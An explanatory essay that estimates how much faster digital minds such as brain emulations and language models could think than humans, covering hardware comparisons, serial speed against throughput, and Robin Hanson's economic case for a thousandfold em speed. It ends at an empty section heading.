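# How much faster digital minds could run than human brains, and what a thousandfold speed-up would mean for work

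## What it means for a mind to run a thousand times faster

A digital mind runs as software on a computer, whether it was copied from a brain or trained from data. Its speed depends on its hardware, so in principle it could think much faster than any person. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions of times, given enough hardware. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson treats a thousand times human speed as typical for minds copied from human brains.

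These figures are speed ratios, meaning the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking a digital mind completes in one hour of clock time. At a ratio of 1,000, the mind does a thousand hours of thinking while a person does one. Clock time is time as the outside world measures it, and subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind does in that time.

Writers disagree about what should count as a digital mind. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, reserved the term for computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, relied on observable traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, and left open whether systems with these traits experience anything. Even by this looser test, he considered digital minds still "largely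 hypothetical". Questions about how fast software thinks and what that means for work don't depend on whether it feels anything, so a broad definition that includes today's language models is more useful here.

The two main kinds of digital mind are brain emulations and trained models. A brain emulation, or "em" in Hanson's shorthand, reproduces the signal processing of a particular human brain and so has that person's habits and memories. Nobody has made one of a human being. Trained models get their abilities from data, and the best known are language models. A language model produces text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation, so it can't produce a token until it has produced the ones before it.

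Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave a median probability of 50% that the first conscious digital mind would be a machine-learning system and 15% that it would be a brain simulation, even though they thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience in principle. Speed relative to a human brain is also easiest to define for an emulation, because one can count how many seconds of brain activity the computer reproduces per second. Language models are the minds whose speed we can actually measure, but we measure it in tokens, and converting tokens into hours of human thought requires further assumptions.

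### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

People use "speed" to mean at least three things. Serial speed is how fast one mind completes steps that must follow one another. Throughput is how much work one mind, or many working in parallel, can finish per unit of time. The third meaning is the number of copies, since adding copies raises throughput without making any single mind faster.

A language model's serial speed can be much lower than its throughput. The usual measure of serial speed is tokens per second per user, the rate at which the model writes one continuous answer. Operators commonly use batching, which means serving many users' requests together on one machine. This lowers the cost but slows each answer. Suppose a machine writes for 100 users at once, at 50 tokens per second each. Its throughput is 5,000 tokens per second, so it produces 2,000 tokens in total every 0.4 seconds,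 but each user waits 40 seconds for a 2,000-token answer.

One mind at 1,000 times human speed and 1,000 minds at human speed both do a thousand hours of thinking per hour, but they may take different amounts of time to finish the same job. Suppose a job would take one person 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The fast mind needs 2,000/1,000 = 2 hours, however the job is structured. The thousand minds may take longer, because some steps can't start until others are finished. If the job takes *W* hours of thinking in all, and the longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before takes *C* of those hours, then *n* minds at human speed need at least *W/n* or *C* hours, whichever is larger.

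| A job of 2,000 hours | One mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 minds at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| No step depends on another | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Longest dependent chain is 100 hours | 2 hours | At least 100 hours |
| Every step depends on the one before | 2 hours | 2,000 hours |

Sorting a warehouse full of old letters by date belongs near the top of this table. Debugging a program, where the result of each test determines what to test next, belongs much nearer the bottom.

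A fast mind with enough memory can do the work of a thousand slow minds by switching between their tasks, but a thousand slow minds can't match the fast one on a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, similarly concludes that a comparable fast mind should be able to do anything a collective can do at least as well. The guide raises one possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but suggests that a single fast mind could try varied approaches at different times. The exception is weaker for exact copies, which start out knowing the same things.

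The table leaves out the time and effort that coordination takes. Some evidence on this comes from teams of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps using software tools. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations, giving both the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Their comparison is fairly close to the one above, because a team could do no more total thinking than a lone agent. On financial analysis, which agents could divide up, teams under a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a game-planning test, where earlier moves constrain later ones, every type of team scored lower than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%.

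Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to agents having to compress what they know into messages to one another, and to each agent having less of the budget left for its own reasoning. Their scores measure how well the systems did, not how long they took, so the study doesn't show how many hours were saved or lost. It does suggest that the right-hand column is optimistic for sequential work, since extra copies can make the result worse without delivering it any sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, likewise found that efficiency does not change in proportion to the number of agents.

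When work can be divided, copies save a lot of time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, a research tool from the AI company Anthropic, where making several tool calls at once cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. That makes them up to ten times faster without any model running faster.

Running faster does not make a mind think better. A mind that misreads balance sheets will misread a thousand times as many in the same time if it runs a thousand times faster.

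### A thousandfold ratio on the clock

A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would need a thousandth of the time to do the same thinking.

| Human thinking | Clock time at a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 29 seconds |
| A working week (40 hours) | 2.4 minutes |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 2 hours |
| A calendar year of unbroken thought (8,760 hours) | 8.8 hours |
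| A career of 40 working years | 80 hours, or a little over three days |

The calendar-year figure is larger than the working-year one only because people sleep, eat and take weekends off. The figure for a digital mind that needed rest would fall between the two.

A mind running a thousand times faster would experience each second on the clock as 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A one-hour meeting with a human colleague would last 1,000 subjective hours, which is half a working year. Even other machines would seem slow. A ten-second wait for a database search, which a person would barely mind, would last 10,000 subjective seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

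The ten seconds might feel like roughly 2.8 hours to an emulation that kept running through the wait. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the correct measure of how much a mind gains from a longer life. Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts that anyone has an account of subjective duration on which it matters for welfare in this way. The conversions above don't depend on this dispute, because they measure how much thinking a mind can do, not how long the time feels. A digital mind also doesn't have to sit through the wait, since its operators can pause it or it can turn to another task. But the task that needed the answer is still held up for ten seconds, in which the mind could otherwise have done 2.8 hours of thinking about it.

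### Speed among the other advantages of software

Speed is only one respect in which software differs from a brain. Tim Genewein, Matija Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, discuss how AI might go from the level of a typical person (AGI, or artificial general intelligence) to a level above large groups of experts (ASI, or artificial superintelligence). They list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more or faster computing:

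- Input and output speed. Current language models can take in several books within seconds.
- Internal processing speed. More computing power can speed up thinking through depth, meaning faster sequential computation, or through breadth, meaning more computation in parallel.
- Working memory and memorisation, both potentially far beyond human capacity.
- Substrate independence, the ability to move from one computer to another, possibly while running.
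- Lossless replication. A copy includes the memories as well as the program, and operators can start, halt, back up and restore copies as they need them.
- Sharing of experience at high bandwidth, so that many instances can learn from what one of them has met with.

Serial speed, which Genewein and colleagues call depth, is thus half of one entry, and it is easily confused with the others. A model that takes in a shelf of books within seconds has remarkable input speed, but that alone is no evidence of how fast it can reason through a long problem. When a company runs ten thousand instances of a model, the gain comes from replication. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances would not make any individual model more intelligent, though it might be enough to staff large organisations of digital workers whose collective abilities are much greater.

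The advantages also combine. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if no single system were cleverer than a person. Their working description of superintelligence requires less speed. The system should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do it in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The claim that digital minds could run a thousand times faster is much stronger and needs separate support.

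The same report lists limits that more intelligence would not remove. One is that the physical world runs in real time. An experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's own biological processes, unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Office work has a similar limit. Staff time is the hours someone spends working on a case, while elapsed time is the whole time from its opening to its close. A case might need two hours of staff time but stay open for ten days, mostly because it is waiting for a customer's reply. At a ratio of 1,000, the two hours shrink to about seven seconds, but the case still takes nearly ten days. The reply is the bottleneck, the step that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

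To assess the thousandfold claim, we need to know how much faster than human brains emulations and existing language models could run, and how much that speed-up would shorten the time it takes to finish work.

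## The hardware argument: neurons against electronic circuits

The usual argument that digital minds could run very fast compares the parts of a brain with those of a computer. Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, fire a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times a second. If electronic parts did the work of neurons, the argument goes, the same thinking would take far less time.

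The argument depends on the fact that the same program can run at different speeds on different computers. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report on what emulating a human brain would require, counts an emulation as a success if it behaves like the original and arrives at the same results, even if it runs faster or slower. The program stores the brain's state at one moment and applies rules to calculate its state at the next. If each update moves the emulated brain forward by *d* seconds and the computer performs *u* updates per second of clock time, the emulation runs at *u* × *d* times human speed. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, 10,000 updates a second would give human speed, and 10 million would give 1,000 times human speed.

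Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the physical Church-Turing thesis for the idea that a computer could do this. The thesis holds that a general-purpose computer can compute anything that a physical system can. They add that the thesis, even if true, doesn't show that the computation is feasible. Comparisons of component speeds are attempts to estimate how large *u* could get.

### The ratios

Bostrom made the best-known comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in full in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times faster. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 120 metres per second or less. Processor cores can communicate optically at the speed of light, about 300 million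 metres per second, which is 2.5 million times faster than the fastest axons.

In an earlier version of the argument, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky assume a faster brain. They start from the fastest neurons observed, which fire 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons, which conduct signals at 150 metres per second. They infer that it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without making it smaller or rewriting its software. At that speed, a subjective year would pass in 31 seconds. They note that in 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge described such minds as "weak superintelligence", meaning a mind that thinks like a human but much faster.

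A more cautious version of the argument allows that reproducing one neural event may take many electronic ones. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), assumes a thousand transistor operations each time a neuron fires. If neurons fire 100 times a second and transistors switch a billion times a second, the electronic version would still be 10,000 times faster.

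| Comparison | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak firing rate and processor clock | 200 per second | 2 billion per second | 10 million |
| Fastest observed firing rate and the same clock | 1,000 per second | 2 billion per second | 2 million |
| Signal speed, with axons at 120 m/s | 120 m/s | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million |
| Signal speed, with axons at 150 m/s | 150 m/s | 300 million m/s | 2 million |
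| Firing rate, at 1,000 operations per firing | 100 per second | 1 million per second | 10,000 |

Thinking requires both switching and sending signals between parts, so the smaller of the two ratios limits the possible speed-up. Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be if it is to run at a given speed. Bostrom calculates that for a signal to travel between any two parts of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

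A digital mind can use its faster signals to be larger than a brain, to think faster, or to do some of both. If its signals travel 2.5 million times faster than a brain's and it thinks 1,000 times faster, it can be 2,500 times as wide before its internal delays, relative to its speed of thought, exceed a brain's. For a brain 15 centimetres across, that allows a machine nearly 400 metres wide, the size of a large building. A millionfold speed-up would limit the machine to less than 40 centimetres, which would require an extraordinarily compact computer.

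Bostrom's illustrations use speed-ups of 10,000 and a million times. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from his *Superintelligence* in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis example is, if anything, an understatement, since a four-hour afternoon would give the emulation 40,000 hours of thinking time, or 20 working years. Bostrom also describes such a mind watching a teacup fall for several subjective hours, which is too long, because a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes at the emulation's speed.

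### A hundred steps in half a second

Slow neurons limit how many steps a brain can perform in sequence. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a paper on brain-like models of computation, derives the limit from reaction times. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for a basic operation. At 5 milliseconds per step, there is time for 500/5 = 100 sequential steps in half a second. The AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were far less general. Bostrom puts the limit at not much more than a hundred sequential operations for anything the brain does in under a second, and suspects that the real number may be a few dozen.

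The brain gets so much done in so few steps because huge numbers of its neurons, of which it has slightly fewer than 100 billion, work at the same time. To speed up this kind of thinking, engineers would therefore have to speed up only a short sequence of steps, provided they had enough circuits to do the work within each step in parallel. If each of the hundred steps took a microsecond, the machine would name the picture in a tenth of a millisecond, 5,000 times faster than a person.

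Not all problems can be broken up in this way. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a paper on the limits and consequences of faster computing, gives adding up a list of numbers as an example of one that can. One processor needs about 1,024 steps to add 1,024 numbers. With enough processors, all the pairs can be added at once, then pairs of those sums, and so on, which takes ten rounds. But calculating how three bodies move under each other's gravity can't be split up like this, because a computer has to know where they are at one moment before it can work out where they will be at the next.

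Electronic hardware is well suited to such chains of dependent steps, unlike a brain. Bostrom therefore expects that a mind combining brain-like pattern recognition with fast sequential processing would do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently. This gain would be in addition to that from running the same brain faster, so an emulation's speed ratio doesn't capture it.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued against the comparison of clock rates in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Erdil accepts that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, has a clock that ticks about once every nanosecond, but the chip finishes nothing useful in that time. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, a read or write to the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and one to the next level of memory takes 200 to 350.

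Language models spend most of their computation on matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers. Because of memory delays and the overhead of starting each operation, an A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 clock cycles, for even the smallest matrix multiplication. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip's capacity takes about 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 cycles.

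A model then has to do many of these in a row. Erdil takes a typical large model to have about 100 layers, the stages that data passes through on the way to the next token, with at least two multiplications in each that must follow one another:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That allows 50 tokens per second, which Erdil describes as not far from human reading speed. Batching raises the chip's throughput but not this serial speed. By this estimate, a language model takes 28 million clock cycles to generate each token, which cancels most of the speed advantage suggested by comparing clock rates with neuron firing rates.

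These figures date from early 2024, and newer hardware has beaten the 20 milliseconds. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern Branwen cites a model running at 1,500 tokens per second on a chip from the company Cerebras. Even on the A100, the 100 microseconds per multiplication reflected a preference for keeping the chip busy. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds. A large model couldn't reach that speed on one chip because its multiplications are too big, and spreading them over many chips adds communication delays. Still, Erdil's 20 milliseconds reflects efficient use of the hardware of the day rather than a hard limit.

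Erdil also compares total computation. By one estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has about the same capacity, though it draws 700 watts and the brain only 20. A leading model in early 2024 probably needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so a brain has enough computing capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, much faster than GPUs were running it. Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, although they could do much more in parallel.

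The estimate of 10¹⁵ operations shows why comparing ticks with firings is misleading. A processor that did one operation per tick, at 2 billion ticks per second, would need 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, to simulate one second of brain activity. It would run 500,000 times slower than the brain, even though its clock is 10 million times faster than a neuron.

But the figure of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second measures throughput, and a brain could not produce a single sequence of tokens that fast. A model's 200 multiplications for each token have to happen in order. If a brain took 5 milliseconds for each multiplication, one token would take a second, 50 times longer than on Erdil's GPU. Nearly all of the brain's capacity comes from working in parallel, so component speed still matters for how soon a single chain of thought could finish.

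One commenter on the post also objects to measuring brains in arithmetic operations. The commenter argues that the figure for a chip measures results a user can get, while the figure for a brain measures internal activity, and a computer might reach the same conclusions with far less computation. Erdil replies that any such savings would come from future software, and that it still makes sense to ask how much computation a given level of ability takes today.

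### Circuits for every connection

Several replies to Erdil try to defend the hardware argument by assuming different hardware. One commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, points out that the brain has dedicated machinery for every connection, while a GPU reuses a limited number of arithmetic units. The engineer argues that a fair comparison would give the model dedicated circuits too. An H100 has about 564,000 multiplying units, by the engineer's count. GPT-3.5 would need one for each of its connections, which the engineer takes to number 175 billion, so it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon.

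The engineer then estimates how fast such a machine could react. A person responds to an event in about 300 milliseconds. Subtracting the time signals spend travelling along nerves to and from the brain leaves 187 milliseconds, enough for 187 layers of neurons at one layer per millisecond. If the chip needs 10 ticks for each layer, it needs 1,870 ticks to react. Its wiring adds almost no delay, so it can use nearly all of its reaction time for those ticks. To react a million times faster than a person, it would have to complete them in about 300 nanoseconds, which takes a clock rate of 6.25 billion ticks per second.

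No mass-produced AI chip runs that fast. At the H100's 1.755 billion ticks per second, the same design would give a ratio of about 280,000. Clock rates are unlikely to rise enough to close the gap soon. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a forum discussion of the same problem, cites a history of processor clocks in which the fastest production chip, from 2012, has a base rate of 5.5 billion ticks per second. Since the early 2000s, most performance gains have come from changes in chip design.

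Erdil answers that distance would limit the clock speed. A machine with 10¹⁵ multiplying units, roughly one for each connection in a human brain, would have about 2 billion times the area of an H100, or about 2 square kilometres. Light needs more than 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so if every tick had to reach the whole machine, the clock could tick only about 300,000 times per second. That is 300 times the engineer's figure of 1,000 steps per second for the brain, and the ratio would be lower still if signals had to make several trips per tick. Erdil concedes that such a slow machine would give off little heat, so engineers might stack its circuits in three dimensions to shorten the distances.

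An engineer would build the hardware from some 10,000 smaller chips rather than as a single chip with a single clock. Each chip could keep its own fast clock, with a cluster of chips for each layer and optical links between them. This removes the limit on the clock, but one chain of thought still has to travel through all the layers, so the delay now occurs between layers.

Combining the two sides' numbers gives a rough estimate of the remaining speed advantage. If 187 layers share 2 square kilometres, each occupies a square about 100 metres wide. A signal that has to cross each layer in turn travels 19 kilometres, which takes light 64 microseconds. A human reaction of 300 milliseconds takes about 4,600 times as long. In glass fibre, where Sandberg puts signals at 70% of the speed of light, the ratio falls to about 3,300. Denser circuits would raise it, and a brain with more elaborate wiring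 than a stack of layers might lower it. Light-speed delay therefore removes most of this design's millionfold advantage but does not rule out a thousandfold one.

Another commenter reaches a similar conclusion from power density. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of chip, assuming the chip is a millimetre thick, while a brain gives off about 0.01. Chip designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster, so the commenter thinks the brain's computations could run several orders of magnitude faster. The power densities differ by a factor of 100,000, but not all of that is available for speed, because by Erdil's figures an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same amount of arithmetic. Dividing by 35 leaves a factor of roughly 3,000. This is close to the estimate based on distance, but I would not read much into that, since both depend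 on guesses about the brain that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Comparing tasks instead of parts

Other commenters would compare how long each system takes to do the same job, instead of comparing components. This only works for jobs that both can do. One commenter suggested using the harder of these tasks, and judged that the language models of early 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people at them. Another expected future AI systems to be at least that much faster at everything involved in founding a company, from reading up on tax law to drafting a job advert, except where they had to wait for other people.

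Erdil warns that a faster AI system may be doing worse work, without denying that AI could think faster than humans. A model with fewer layers writes faster because it has a shorter chain of multiplications to do, but it usually writes less well. GPT-3.5 took less time per token than the more capable GPT-4, and a program that picked tokens at random could be faster than both. A pocket calculator is faster still, but it only does arithmetic. Erdil describes a trade-off between quality and serial speed, in which serial speed tends to fall as developers make systems more general and give them harder tasks.

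Erdil points out that around 1997 chess programs on ordinary computers could play at the level of the best humans only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, needed a supercomputer to play at that level at tournament pace. An AI system that matches human experts by searching through many possibilities could likewise start out slower than they are, however fast its chips are.

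A speed ratio therefore means little unless the quality of the work stays the same. Speeding up an emulation preserves quality almost automatically, because the same program runs on a faster machine, but many of the ways to make a trained model faster also change what it can do.

Gwern is much more optimistic about how far developers could push serial speed, and argues that there is "no law of nature that human thought is a natural speed limit". In the Cerebras example, a model finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut this to around 10 milliseconds, making it another 150 times faster. Some of these improvements are to the hardware, such as faster clocks with stronger cooling, or chips with one model wired permanently into their circuits. Others shorten the chain of steps, for example by merging several layers into one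 wide layer, compressing the model's intermediate reasoning, or using a larger vocabulary so that each token carries more of the program.

Erdil's trade-off applies to several of these, because a smaller model with fewer layers may make more mistakes. Gwern suggests running ten fast copies side by side and having another pick the best answer, which recovers some quality by using more hardware instead of more time. This works best where a good answer is easy to recognise. The 10 milliseconds is Gwern's guess about what is possible, and he doubts that anyone would often need complicated programs that quickly.

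### Physical room and practical speed

Physical limits allow faster switching than any of these designs would use. Sandberg notes that semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, a thousandth of a nanosecond. He puts the limit for ordinary matter at around 10¹⁵ changes of state per second, beyond which the energy involved starts to break chemical bonds. Computers in 2018 were about five orders of magnitude below that limit. Communication has much less room to speed up, because signals already travel at close to the speed of light. A signal covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a computer whose parts must all interact in less time than that has to be smaller than a shoebox.

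The hardware argument shows that human speed isn't a natural limit on thinking, and that a thousandfold speed-up wouldn't require impossible components. It gives much weaker support for a millionfold speed-up, which would need very compact machines, and it can't establish how fast any particular mind would run. That depends on how many steps the mind's program has to do in sequence, how well engineers can spread each step across circuits, and how much someone will pay to have the answer sooner.

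Hardware and power requirements matter even if the engineering works. On Erdil's figures, running a brain's worth of computation at 1,000 times human speed would take about 1,000 H100s and 700 kilowatts, assuming the chips could share the work without losing time. A thousand human brains do the same amount of thinking on 20 kilowatts. The engineer who proposed dedicated circuits for every connection doubts that anyone would build them, because slower systems that share hardware produce more economic value from the same silicon and power. Hanson's thousandfold figure for emulations comes from this kind of reasoning about cost, and from an assumption about how the price of running a mind rises with its speed.

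## Why a thousand: the economics of choosing a mind's speed

Hanson estimates that emulations in a competitive economy would usually run a thousand times as fast as human brains, which may be far below the speed that hardware could reach. He treats speed as something people buy, with supply depending on what each speed costs and demand on what it is worth to the emulations and the firms that employ them.

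### What a faster mind costs

In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes how the cost of running an emulation rises with its speed. Because brain cells work in parallel, an operator could speed up an emulation by dividing its cells among more processors. Doubling the speed would take about twice the hardware and cost about twice as much. Hanson expects this to hold up to perhaps a million times human speed. Past that point, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and that percentage rises towards infinity as the emulation nears the fastest feasible speed, perhaps a billion times human speed.

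In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson defines the "top cheap" speed as the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. His estimate of at least a million times human speed assumes that a program could work out when a neuron fires within 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits, and that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make those circuits worth using. If energy and cooling cost too much, the top cheap speed would be lower. The previous section's rough estimates from light delay and power density were only a few thousand. On those estimates, a thousandfold speed-up would still be in the cheap range, but only by a factor of a few.

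Very slow minds have a different problem, which is that they still have to pay for storage. Let *p* be the hourly cost of the processing that a mind needs at human speed, *m* the hourly cost of storing its memories, and *r* its speed ratio. Then:

cost per hour of clock time = *m* + *p* × *r*

cost per subjective hour = *m*/*r* + *p*

Halving the speed halves the processing bill but leaves the storage bill unchanged. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing down further stops being worthwhile at around the speed where the two bills are equal, *r* = *m*/*p*. Using estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity, Hanson put this speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. A mind running at the middle estimate since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

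For fast minds, storage is a negligible part of the cost, so a subjective hour costs about the same at every speed from human up to the top cheap speed. One em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does as many hours of thinking. Within this range, the choice of speed therefore depends on what speed is useful for rather than on cost.

Ems could also change speed. Hanson suggests that short bursts of higher speed might be cheap if the hardware can briefly absorb the extra heat. For a longer change, an em could move to different hardware, though this might be expensive.

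### What a faster mind is good for

An em that controls a machine or a body needs to keep up with its natural rhythm. Human limbs swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are about as long. Reacting faster would sometimes help, but Hanson thinks it would cost too much. Smaller bodies move more quickly, so they suit faster minds. According to The Age of Em's *Introduction*, a robotic body that felt natural to an em at 1,000 times human speed would be two millimetres tall. Most ems would work in virtual reality, though, so only a minority would run at a speed set by a physical body or machine.

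Conversation pushes ems towards shared speeds. Those who often talk to humans would run at close to human speed, and those who talk mainly to each other would benefit from running at their colleagues' speed. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at standard values, each about eight times the one below. If one standard were 1,000 times human speed, the next ones down and up would be 125 and 8,000. When ems from different speed classes met, the slower one could move to faster hardware while they talked.

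Hanson expects firms to use faster ems on any project that would otherwise take up a large part of the economy's doubling time, or that has to finish before a rival's. Firms could also speed up only the ems working on a late section, so that it doesn't hold up the rest. Faster ems help only where the delay comes from thinking.

The argument for fast managers and designers is that they reduce the need for coordination between workers. If two tasks depend closely on each other, a firm can assign them to two ems who talk from time to time, or to one em who runs twice as fast and does both. The single em must switch between tasks and is probably less skilled at one of them, but no information is lost between workers. Hanson thinks this trade-off would often be worth it in large designs, and that one very fast em might write every part of a big software system. He also imagines a single em filling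 the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation. Speed would also help this boss in negotiations, because the faster side has more time to think between replies.

Speed can also shorten rest. Ems still need sleep and leisure, and their employers would want these to take as little clock time as possible. Suppose an em works 12 subjective hours a day at 1,000 times human speed and rests for the other 12. If it rests at the same speed, the break takes 43 seconds on the clock and the em works only half the time. If it rests at 8,000 times human speed, the break takes 5.4 seconds and the em works 89% of the time. Since the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, the faster rest costs no more in total.

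### How far apart fast minds can be

Most of these considerations favour higher speeds. The main one against is that signals take time to travel, and a faster mind notices shorter delays.

Suppose a conversation feels natural as long as a signal can go to the other person and back within 0.1 subjective seconds, which is a little less than a typical human reaction time. For a mind with speed ratio *r*, that is 0.1/*r* seconds on the clock. Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second and has to cover the distance twice, so the farthest partner can be:

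300,000 × (0.1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 15,000/*r* kilometres away

At a ratio of 1,000 this gives 15 kilometres, which is also Hanson's limit for "kilo-ems", his name for ems at that speed. In glass fibre, where signals travel more slowly, the limit would be 10.5 kilometres. The table also shows how much the limit depends on the delay people will accept.

| Speed ratio | Farthest partner with a delay of 0.1 subjective seconds | Farthest partner with a delay of 2 subjective seconds |
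|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 100 | 150 km | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 300 km |
| 10,000 | 1.5 km | 30 km |
| 1 million | 15 m | 300 m |

The two-second delay comes from the engineer Keith Henson, whose forecast Hanson discusses in Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*. Henson expected uploaded people to run about a million times faster than humans, because intelligence is attractive and everyone would want to think faster than whoever they were trying to impress. At that speed, a maximum delay of two subjective seconds limits a community to 300 metres across. Henson pictured about 28 million minds in each community, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling. With minds packed one layer deep, every tenfold increase in speed makes the largest possible community a hundred times smaller.

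Hanson objected that ems don't reproduce through sex and that competition would weed out those who spent heavily on sex. He also said that a millionfold speed-up should cost a million times as much, which ems might not be able to afford. By his own cost rule, though, an em who worked at that speed would also do a million times as much work, so this objection applies mainly to speed bought for show.

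Hanson also objects that conversation without delay has never mattered much to the size of cities or cultures. People shared cultures when letters took weeks, and travel times affected the size of cities more than talking distance did. This is a fair point against Henson, but it also weakens Hanson's own use of the 15-kilometre limit. If ems could tolerate some delay, as letter-writers did, they could run at more than 1,000 times human speed and still do business across a city.

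Physical travel would be much slower than talk. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), gives the example of a one-hour hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles, which would last about 40 subjective days for an em running at 1,000 times human speed.

### Why the book settles on a thousand

The Age of Em mentions two advantages of running at about a thousand times human speed. Ems at this speed need little retraining during a subjective career of a hundred years, and they can hold virtual meetings with others anywhere in their city without a noticeable delay.

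Hanson expects an em economy to double roughly every month. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so that what they learned at the start stays useful to the end. To fit 100 years into a month, an em has to run at 100 × 12 = 1,200 times human speed. At 1,000 times, a month holds about 83 subjective years, which Hanson rounded to a century in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast.

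Slower ems would see their jobs change more during their careers. At 100 times human speed, a career of 100 subjective years takes one calendar year, during which the economy doubles 12 times and becomes about 4,000 times larger. Ems couldn't simply keep retraining if, as Hanson expects, minds become less flexible with experience and stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries.

Faster ems would have more stable jobs but fewer people they could talk to without delay. At 8,000 times human speed, those people would have to be less than two kilometres away. A thousand times human speed is therefore about the fastest an em can run and still talk freely across a city 15 kilometres wide, and about the slowest it can run and still complete a career in the time the economy takes to double.

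In *Variations*, a chapter on how the em era would change over time, Hanson puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000, or between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. The first ems would run at close to human speed, and most would soon move to a much faster common speed. After that, typical speeds might slowly fall as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them. In a city 60 kilometres wide, keeping signal delays within 0.1 subjective seconds would bring the speed down to 250 times human speed.

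The career argument is even more sensitive to the growth forecast. If the economy doubled once a year, a hundred-year career would fit into one doubling at 100 times human speed. At today's pace, with a doubling about every 15 years, 7 times human speed would be enough. The argument isn't circular, because Hanson doesn't think faster minds would speed up growth much. But someone who rejects monthly doubling has little reason to accept the figure of a thousand on these grounds.

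Some ems could run much faster or slower than the typical speed. Hanson considers speeds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, so the fastest ems would cost a trillion times as much to run as the slowest. Retired ems would run slowly, while bosses and software engineers would run faster than other workers. Hanson expects the standard speeds to become something like social classes, with higher status for faster ems.

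### Other forecasts of speed

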